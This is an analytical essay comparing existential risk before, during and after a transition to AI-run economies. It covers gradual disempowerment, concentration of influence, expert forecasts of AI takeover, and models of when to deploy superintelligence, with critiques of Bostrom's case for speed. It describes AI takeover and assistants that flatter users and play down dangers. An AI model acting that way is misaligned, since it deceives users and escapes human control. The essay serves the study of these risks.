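*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also gives a more convincing version of the argument. In it, there are twenty leading AI companies in several rival countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies sell them. Anyone who uses cautious machines, or builds none, grows poorer relative to everyone else. Others come to believe that letting machines pursue their own projects is fine, partly because the belief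 justifies what they already do. By this stage, many of the world's leaders no longer want truthful advisers, even if they are available.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing people who slide towards disaster without organising against it, and for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People have often resisted new technologies or changed how society uses them. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

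Resistance may be less effective against machines than it was in the past, however, because strikes don't work if employers no longer need the workers. Resistance would be most likely to succeed early, while employers and armies still depended on people. Jedlička also warns that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict. A violent struggle over automation would make the transition, or even the period before it, more dangerous, but it might prevent a slow loss of control later.

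The essay's most practical reply is that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, when they will know much more and have AI to help them. This works as long as those who see the problem still have the power to fix it. If the people who lose influence first are the ones most willing to act, each year of waiting leaves them less able to do so.

### When influence stops changing hands

Christiano argued in 2014 that machine intelligence could make the distribution of influence unusually permanent. The argument starts from a simple model in which this year's resources produce next year's, and people own whatever their resources produce. Someone who has 1% of the world's resources and reinvests everything keeps a 1% share, which grows if others spend some of their resources.

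Suppose two groups each own half of the world's capital and earn 20% a year. One reinvests all its income, and the other spends a quarter and reinvests the rest. After fifty years the first group owns about 89% of the capital, and after a hundred years nearly 99%. Eventually the most patient investors own almost everything, and the distribution stops changing.

The real world has never worked like this. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's. Christiano's explanation is that people have always been the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. A rich family can leave its land to its children but can't make them share its goals. It also needs workers, who have goals of their own. If machines replaced those workers, the important resources would be machines, land, materials and ideas. Their owners could control these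 and pass them on with instructions for their use.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of inequality. As long as production needs both people and machines, extra machines are of little use without workers to run them, so adding machines raises wages and limits how far wealth can concentrate. When machines can do all the work, this limit disappears, and nearly everything may eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to those of their heirs who save the most. AI might also remove the shocks that used to break up fortunes, such as wars and heirs who squandered their inheritance.

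But property lasts only as long as somebody enforces it. A government could tax capital heavily and share out the proceeds, and the essay argues that democracies would find this easier once they no longer had to reward hard work. The main obstacle is that owners could move their capital abroad, so countries would have to cooperate. The essay also suggests that people could keep political power without being useful, because the ability to cause destruction gives power too. That would be a risky foundation for democracy, because if ordinary citizens could do enough harm to make governments listen, a few of them might be able to end civilisation.

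Great inequality is not an existential catastrophe in itself, since the owners might govern well or give most of their wealth away. Christiano's argument matters for existential risk because a bad distribution of influence would be very hard to undo. He worries especially that much of the influence could pass to machines with alien values before the distribution became fixed. People might then lose most of their future without any single event they would recognise as a disaster.

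### Which period does a bad lock-in belong to?

A lock-in could end the danger or be the catastrophe itself. If machines permanently enforced peace, protected people's rights and left them room to change their minds, almost no existential risk would remain. The risk would also be over if machines permanently enforced one person's will, because the catastrophe would already have happened. A low hazard rate after the transition is therefore good news only if civilisation still has most of its future ahead of it.

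The date of a bad lock-in can decide which period looks more dangerous. Imagine 100 civilisations that enter the transition. Ten of them suffer a war or an AI takeover during it. Another ten fall under a bad and eventually permanent order, and forty reach lasting safety. The remaining forty settle nothing, and twelve of them meet with a catastrophe in the thousand years after the transition. These numbers are invented, but the total is 32 catastrophes whichever way one assigns them:

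| When the bad lock-ins become irreversible | Risk of the transition | Risk of the next thousand years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All during the transition | 20% | 15% |
| Half during it and half after | 15% | 20% |
| All after the transition | 10% | 24% |

The risks in the last column apply only to civilisations still intact when the transition ends, of which there are 80 in the first row and 90 in the last. In this example, the transition is the riskier period only if at least about three quarters of the bad lock-ins become irreversible before it ends.

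A coup by someone with an obedient machine army would probably count towards the transition, because within months the regime might be impossible to remove. Christiano's concentration of ownership is harder to assign to one period. Who owns the machines might be settled during the transition, but governments could still change this for as long as they could tax the owners and enforce their own decisions. If the owners' machines became strong enough to resist a government fifty years later, the catastrophe would belong to the later period, even though its causes lay in the transition. Gradual disempowerment could fall in either period, since it may take centuries or, as *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns, only a few years.

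## What do forecasts say about each period?

A forecast helps compare the periods only if it includes when a catastrophe would happen. Most forecasts give a single probability of catastrophe by a fixed year, usually 2100, without dividing it between the periods.

### The estimates of 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely humans were to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

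The question is close to one about existential risk, but not the same. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely but might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gets much lower estimates from a broader group. Its panel has more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry professionals, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters (*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The experts put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according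 to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The panel also answered for two scenarios, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert's figures are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, they are 1%, 5% and 10%. Three dates are enough to work out rough yearly rates:

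| | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress, chance if none has happened yet | 0.08% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Slow progress, yearly rate | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid progress, chance if none has happened yet | 1% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Rapid progress, yearly rate | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

With rapid progress, machines could do nearly all the work soon after 2030, so most of the years after 2050 would probably come after the transition. The yearly risk halves after 2050, but the next fifty years still carry slightly more total risk (5.3%) than all the years before them (5%). With slow progress, the yearly risk more than doubles after 2030 and falls back after 2050, which would fit a transition in the 2030s and 2040s. But the next fifty years again carry about as much total risk as the years before them.

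This is the closest any large panel comes to supporting the claim that the transition is not clearly the riskiest period, though only indirectly. Most such catastrophes might not be existential, and the question leaves out a coup or loss of control that kills few people. Each figure is also a separate median, so perhaps no single expert holds this combination of views.

If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributes about two thirds of the risk to AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes about 30% of the risk to AI.

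### Older estimates and what has replaced them

The best-known older figures are in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI. These were one philosopher's judgements. In the summit survey, 59 people have since answered a similar question, though most of them probably knew Ord's numbers.

Carlsmith first put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, then raised it to above 10%. No recent survey repeats that exact question, and the summit's question is broader because it covers every cause and extends thirty years further.

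In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The institute's current panel has replaced the tournament as a source on AI catastrophes in general, but the tournament is still useful on extinction because the panel's published questions concern the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

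A year later, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about the future of their field. Of those who gave an opinion on superhuman AI, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The question had no end date, so nobody can turn the answers into yearly rates. The institute's panel now provides newer forecasts with clearer dates, but from a much smaller group.

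### Why a total by 2100 cannot rank the periods

A 25% risk over the 75 years to 2100 is a cumulative hazard of 0.29. That is about 0.38% a year if spread evenly, or about 2.9% a year if concentrated in ten years. The summit's respondents could have meant either, or anything in between.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the transition starts in eight years and lasts ten. That leaves 57 years after it and before 2100:

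| How the 25% is spread | Eight years before | Ten-year transition | 57 years after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly | 3.0% | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| Yearly rate ten times higher in the transition | 1.4% | 16.0% | 9.5% |
| All in the transition | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The transition carries more total risk than the 57 years after it only if its yearly risk is more than 5.7 times as high. The survey included no questions about how the yearly risks compare or about anything after 2100.

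The start date is just as uncertain. The median summit attendee gave an even chance that, by 2033, AI could do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation later, in 2050, assuming it arrives this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). A catastrophe in 2048 might therefore come after the transition on the attendees' dates, but before or during it on the panel's.

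### Christiano's ten years

One of the few estimates tied to an event instead of a date is nearly four years old. Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, gave separate probabilities for several bad outcomes, most of them within ten years of building "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete:

| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by systems that humans build | 15% |
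| Takeover by later systems that AI builds | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The second and third rows add up to the first, and the 11% is part of the 20%. Since takeover accounts for at most 22 of the 46 percentage points, more than half of the danger comes from something else. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI doesn't kill us itself but speeds up technological change so much that something else does shortly afterwards. This is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about institutions that can't keep up. Someone else who published similar numbers doubted this part because they thought the world is robust and would take active effort to derail.

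Christiano's 46%, spread over ten years, is about 6% a year, or sixteen times the rate from spreading the summit's median evenly to 2100. But his ten years begin when machines become able to replace human labour, so they probably cover the end of the transition and the start of the period after. The 15% for takeover by systems built by humans fits the transition better, because it includes any takeover before human mental work becomes basically obsolete.

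Christiano also gives no figure for the risk after the ten years. If civilisation survived those years, a later hazard of only 0.06% a year would add up to another 46% risk within a thousand years. The estimate therefore strongly suggests that Christiano thinks the years around the transition are more dangerous per year than the present, but it does not show which period has the highest total risk.

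Christiano asks readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and says his answer to the same question might be 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% estimate for takeover has much to do with his work as an alignment researcher, and he doesn't recommend deferring even to that. The figures assume people will try to prevent a catastrophe. If no one tried to avoid takeover, he would raise the 15% to something closer to 50%.

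Other estimates for short periods have different problems. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of permanently losing control, which Gan's model uses, applies only to an 18-month sprint at full speed. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. That averages at least 1% a year, but it covers the decade starting now, even if the transition starts at a different time.

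### The survey that asked about later centuries

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports how the participants divided the risk from AI between this century and later ones, a question almost nobody else has asked.

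The question covered several bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. Here are the median answers, with yearly rates that assume none of these outcomes has already happened:

| | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned group | 35% | 3% | 1% |
| Concerned group, yearly rate | 0.56% | 0.05% | 0.002% |
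| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% |
| Sceptics, yearly rate | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.03% |

The concerned group's answers look like a time of perils, with almost nine times as much risk before 2100 as in the nine centuries afterwards. The group expects that in 2045 AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Some of the 35% risk they put before 2100 could fall after the transition ends, but a large share would have to for the period after the transition to be riskier than the transition itself.

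The sceptics expect most of the danger to come later, but they also expect AI to displace humans much later, in 2450. They are 90% confident that AI will outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, but think that a long tail of important tasks will still need humans and that companies may be slow to use such AI, or may not use it widely. If the machine-run economy arrives nearer to 2450 than to 2100, much of the sceptics' later risk belongs to the transition. The two groups could then agree that the transition is the dangerous part and disagree mainly about when it happens.

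The sceptics' three medians add up to about 40%, although their median for no bad outcome in the thousand years was 70%. Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%, and with 11 people in each group, one or two different answers could change the medians considerably. The outcomes also include more than existential catastrophe.

The same participants disagreed about whether global output growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070 would make an existential catastrophe by 2100 more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such fast growth as evidence that people can control powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. The concerned camp was itself divided, with six of its 11 members thinking that such growth would make a catastrophe less likely.

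### Who answers, and what exactly they are asked

People who think existential risk is high are more likely to work on it, and so to be invited to a summit about it. One critic of the summit survey objected that organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had recommended memos by central figures before polling them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, but agreed that the attendees were a selected group. In the 2023 study, researchers deliberately chose two groups that disagreed, so its figures show what each camp thinks but not how many people belong to each.

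The wording of a question can matter even more than the selection of forecasters. In the 2023 study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or at least a million years with either a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million. The sceptics gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing one by 2100. They gave a 1% chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, and a 7.6% chance of the wider set of bad outcomes from AI, more than sixty times their first figure. The concerned group's three figures were 20%, 32% and 35%.

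The narrow definition leaves out many catastrophes in which machines take control but the economy keeps growing and a few million people survive. One critic estimated that it covers about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI takeover. A person could therefore accept the sceptics' 0.12% estimate and still think AI has a much higher chance of ruining the future.

Forecasts of timing are also inconsistent. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Depending on which date is used, the transition could fall in this century or the next.

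MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another recent survey, uses "catastrophic" for much smaller harms. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) describes such outcomes as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If the 18 risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave roughly a 16% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The two surveys are consistent only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely.

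### Superforecasters and experts

Eight weeks of discussion in 2023 did little to close the gap. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that seeing their own peers change their minds was one of the things most likely to sway people in either group.

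Track records don't settle the question either. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress AI made on four tests, and domain experts had given it 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025.

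This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' late dates for powerful AI, but a weaker reason to discount their low estimates of risk. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was not significantly related to how much long-term risk people expected. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple prediction that nothing would change. That prediction is hard to beat over two or three years, but a transition to a machine-run economy would by definition make it wrong.

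Harford mocks the habit of making up a number and calling it P(doom), the probability of doom. His complaint is fair when the number has no date and no definition of doom. But people who refuse to give numbers still have to decide how much to spend on safety, and if the sceptics had answered in vague words like "serious risk", readers could not have seen that their answers differed sixty-fold.

### Which comparisons the figures support

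Christiano, the concerned group and most of the summit's attendees probably think the transition is riskier than the period before it. Even if the attendees' 25% risk were spread evenly over time, a ten-year transition would carry a 3.8% risk. That is about nine times the rough 0.4% extinction risk for the years since 1945, though the 0.4% leaves out permanent collapse. The tournament superforecasters' figures don't support this ranking, because they put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, no higher than the estimate for the past.

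Support for the claim that the transition is riskier than the period after it comes mainly from 11 concerned people in 2023. Forecasts by the institute's current experts suggest the opposite if AI progresses rapidly, but the experts were asked only about mass deaths up to 2100.

A useful survey would tie its questions to the periods themselves. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried something similar in a small pilot, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about effects on society under several hypothetical developments. A survey on the three periods could ask:

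1. Looking back from today, how likely was an existential catastrophe between 1945 and now?
2. In which years will machines first do a tenth of the economy's work, and then nine tenths?
3. If civilisation reaches the first of those points with its future intact, how likely is an existential catastrophe, from any cause, before the second?
4. If it reaches the second point intact, how likely is one in the next hundred years, and in the next thousand?
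5. How confident are you that the transition is riskier than each of the other periods?

The last question is needed because average risks do not show how confident someone is about which period is riskier. Suppose a person thinks the transition's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 59%, and is sure that the risk over the following thousand years is 10%. The transition's average risk is 30%, three times the later risk, but the person is only 50% confident that the transition is riskier.

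AI systems could cheaply answer many differently worded versions of such a survey. The dashboard in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) already publishes weekly forecasts of catastrophes by several leading models, including some that depend on how fast AI advances. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else did, among the remaining challenges. Questions 3 and 4 are conditional, and nobody could check the answers for decades at least.

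## What follows for safety work and timing if the transition is no riskier?

If the transition is no riskier than the periods around it, making it safer may seem less urgent. That doesn't follow, because all three periods could be very dangerous. The value of safety work depends on how much risk there is, how much of it the work can remove, and how likely civilisation is to survive afterwards. Here are four invented cases, each for a civilisation that has just reached the transition:

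| Risk of the transition | Risk of the period after | Share of the transition's risk that the work removes | Gain in the chance of surviving both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | One tenth | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% | 30% | One tenth | 1.4 percentage points |
| 20% | 30% | One hundredth | 0.14 percentage points |
| 20% | 90% | One tenth | 0.2 percentage points |

The transition is the riskier of the two periods only in the case where its risk is 5%. But removing a tenth of its risk achieves nearly three times as much in the case where its risk is 20% and the risk afterwards is 30%, because there is more risk to remove. Which period is riskier matters only indirectly. If the period after carries a 90% risk, most civilisations that survive the transition perish later, so helping them survive it achieves less. Thorstad's result on the value of reducing risk depends on the same effect.

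The ranking also doesn't show which period to work on. If the risk is 20% during the transition and 30% afterward, cutting the later risk by a tenth would raise the chance of getting through both periods by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for cutting the transition's risk by the same fraction. But people alive today have few ways to reduce the later risk, and people living then will know far more about the dangers they face. The transition's risk can only be reduced before the transition is over.

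### When is the best time to deploy?

Timing is harder, because waiting can reduce one risk while another builds up. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this trade-off, which D. Binder published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021. The model concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Until someone deploys it, civilisation faces a background hazard δ from other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Deployment carries a one-off risk p, which falls at a rate λ as safety research continues. If deployment succeeds, the model assumes the AI protects people from all other existential risks.

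If people deploy after t years, the chance of getting through both the wait and the deployment is

e^(−δt) × (1 − p)

Waiting slightly longer, for a time dt, lowers the deployment risk by λp dt. It also adds a background risk of δ dt, but that matters only in the fraction 1 − p of cases in which deployment would have succeeded. The best moment comes when the gain and the loss are equal:

λp = δ(1 − p), so p = δ/(δ + λ)

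Suppose the deployment risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, people should wait about thirty years, until the deployment risk is about 1%. Their chance of surviving both the wait and the deployment is then 96%. If the background hazard is 1% a year, they should wait about eight years, until the deployment risk is about 9%, which gives them an 84% chance of surviving both. Deploying immediately gives them an 80% chance of survival.

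With the lower hazard, thirty years of waiting carry a risk of about 3% and deployment only 1%. Deployment would have been the more dangerous period if people had not waited, though a historian might later conclude that it never was. The ranking of the periods therefore depends partly on what people do about the danger, so a reassuring ranking is a poor reason to do less about it.

The most doubtful assumption is that successful deployment ends all other risk. Suppose that a hazard δ′ remains afterwards, and that people want civilisation to last as long as possible on average. It is then best to deploy when the deployment risk has fallen to (δ − δ′)/(δ + λ). If the hazard is 1% a year before deployment and 0.5% after it, people should wait until the deployment risk is about 4.5%. If the later hazard is at least as high as the earlier one, deployment can't extend civilisation's expected lifespan.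 Whether each year after the transition would be safer than each year before it therefore matters more for timing than whether the transition is the riskiest of the three periods.

The formula also shows why people in more personal danger may accept more risk for everyone. Suppose a government sees a 1% chance each year that a war will destroy its country, while humanity as a whole faces an existential hazard of only 0.1%. If the government cares mainly about its own survival, it will deploy at a 9% risk, although 1% would be best for humanity. Countries that were never in danger from the war would share the risk of deployment.

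Safety research could prompt such a government to deploy sooner. If a new technique cut the deployment risk from 12% to 8%, the government would deploy immediately, at a risk still far too high for everyone else. But without the technique, the risk would have fallen to 9% within about three years, and the government would have deployed then. The technique therefore does harm only if something during those three years, such as a peace treaty, would have changed the government's mind.

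### Bostrom's case for moving soon

Bostrom's 2026 paper applies the same kind of calculation to individuals, who face a much higher hazard than countries do because everyone eventually dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his comparison with heart surgery, these deaths correspond to the disease.

The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Their average remaining life expectancy is about 40 years, or a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Bostrom supposes that successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone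 was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit on that chance would be 33%.

Usually people can also wait for the technology to become safer. These are the waits that maximise life expectancy, together with the risk that remains at launch if people do wait:

| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 95% | Risk left after waiting |
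| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |

(The paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31. A reader of the version that Bostrom posted on the forum LessWrong noticed the slip, and the paper's own formula confirms the correction.)

Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. When research is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying, so waits are also short unless the starting risk is extreme. Waits are longest when research speed is intermediate.

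Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers, which can change a great deal with assumptions about what people value. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch immediately. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best wait returns to zero. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already expect, it becomes 4.4 years.

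The paper's practical advice comes from a version of its model in which safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause between having the system and deploying it is 1.3 years.

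If the system would normally be five years away but people could build it sooner, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". One reader compared it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The worry is fair because the plan works only if someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom accepts that the leading AI companies are at most a few months ahead of their rivals, so the leader could not pause for long without losing its lead.

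He also considers pauses that governments impose. A national ban with an exception for the military could push the work into secret programmes with less oversight. A global ban would leave fewer places to do the work secretly, but it might become permanent, and the organisation enforcing it could turn into a tyranny. If companies kept improving chips and software during a pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously fast. One critic replied that many of these are examples of a pause failing, and that they give no reason to think racing ahead is safer. That is true, but anyone choosing a policy still has to allow for the chance that it fails.

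Bostrom's most useful refinement is to replace a fixed launch date with a rule under which people launch soon if the system keeps passing safety tests and wait longer if it keeps failing them. He notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

### Whose interests count?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper leaves out almost everything people care about except their own well-being. Many people want humanity to continue after they die. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject the paper doesn't mention.

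The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point about people's wishes in the LessWrong discussion. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He also pointed out that the paper considers people's concern for their families, which favours waiting if they want a long life for their children and moving sooner if they want one for their parents. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had put off. He added that working out the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who makes it. This addresses part of Häggström's complaint about consent, but it doesn't explain why a few companies should be free to decide for everyone.

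Oliver Habryka, another critic, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka granted this but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. Bostrom also defended the exercise, saying that philosophers routinely work out what follows from different positions.

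Häggström worries that Bostrom, when challenged, can retreat to saying he was only exploring one view, while policymakers take the case for speed literally. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that people might well use the paper that way.

The paper measures average life expectancy, which does not track existential risk. A reader illustrated this by comparing a 97% chance that everyone dies with a policy that certainly kills 97% of people, where survivors gain the same long lives in either case. Average life expectancy is the same, so the simplest model treats the two as equally good. Both are horrifying, but only the first is likely to end humanity, since the survivors of the second could rebuild. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk.

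Other readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using obedient machines to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The version of the model that counts only years of life has a serious gap here, because a dictator who cured ageing would count as a success even if the dictatorship lasted forever and was therefore an existential catastrophe.

The best wait can change by decades once future generations count. One reader reran the model for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, but supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. The table below adds the results of Binder's model, in which only humanity's survival matters:

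| What people aim for | Best wait | Risk left at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The longest lives for people alive now | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, but giving up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | 11 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year | About 30 years | 1% |
| Humanity's survival, with a background hazard of 1% a year | About 8 years | 9% |

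People alive today could cut the launch risk by two thirds by giving up a tenth of their life expectancy, a small sacrifice because they would still expect to live about 1,000 years. But concern for future generations doesn't always favour a long wait, because waiting puts them at risk too if the world is already very dangerous.

### Would faster AI reduce other dangers?

In 2015 Christiano believed that faster progress in machine intelligence might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015*. He also thought other considerations offset this, such as using AI to deal with other existential risks, and he was highly uncertain whether faster progress would be good or bad overall. His 2023 estimates give some reason to discount that benefit, since he attributed more than half of the danger in the years after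 powerful AI to something other than AI takeover.

Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on global risks, tried to estimate the size of the two effects. It started from a 2008 survey at a conference on catastrophic risks, in which the median answers were a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, the other 14 points are about 0.16 points a year. If safe AI would end those other risks, having it five years sooner would avoid about 0.8 points. Speeding up AI would then reduce the total risk of extinction unless it raised the risk from AI from 5% to more than 5.8%.

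Whether speeding up would raise the risk that much depends on how useful the lost years of safety research would have been. If twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI, each year lowers that risk by 0.125 points on average. Speeding up by a year avoids 0.16 points of other risk, so it would slightly reduce the total.

Ord's 2020 figures reverse this result, because they put the risk from everything except AI at only about 0.07 percentage points a year. If twenty years of research would halve his 10% risk from AI, each year of research would remove an average of 0.25 points, more than three times the risk from a year's exposure to other dangers. Both results are uncertain, because nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces the risk from AI.

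*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the bolder guess that the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 would be 50%, and assumes that each year of alignment research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters together add less than 0.01 percentage points a year, so they can't justify hurrying. The best argument for speed is that aligned AI might arrive in time to protect people from other new technologies, such as engineered viruses.

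That argument depends on which technology comes first. In an example from Open Philanthropy, advanced AI is due in 2050 and a dangerous manufacturing technology in 2060. Bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce that danger, because AI would have come first anyway. Speeding up AI helps against a dangerous technology only if it moves AI ahead of that technology or shortens the time people are exposed to it. It does harm if AI helps people develop the technology sooner.

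### Policies that depend on the ranking, and policies that don't

Reducing the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics looks sensible whichever period is the most dangerous, because it makes the present safer and gives people more time to make AI safe. In Binder's model, with a starting deployment risk of 20%, cutting the background hazard from 1% to 0.1% a year would raise the chance of success from 84% to 90% if people still deployed AI after eight years, and to 96% if they used the added safety to wait thirty years. Defences such as clean indoor air would also keep working after the transition.

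Alignment research also helps under every ranking. If the transition is the most dangerous period, the research makes the first powerful machines safer. If the period after is worse, people will need aligned machines to help them check later ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds work on AI governance, better analysis of existential risks, and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Keeping important decisions reversible also helps, since a bad outcome could be locked in during the transition or long after it.

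A short pause before deployment is nearly as robust, provided researchers can study the system during it. If risk falls by 70% a year, as in Bostrom's scenario, a pause of just under four months would cut a 20% risk to about 14%. With a background hazard of 1% a year, the pause would add about 0.3 percentage points of risk. Even at 10% a year, it would add only about 3. Getting rival companies and governments to pause together would be difficult, so agreements on testing and inspection are worth preparing early.

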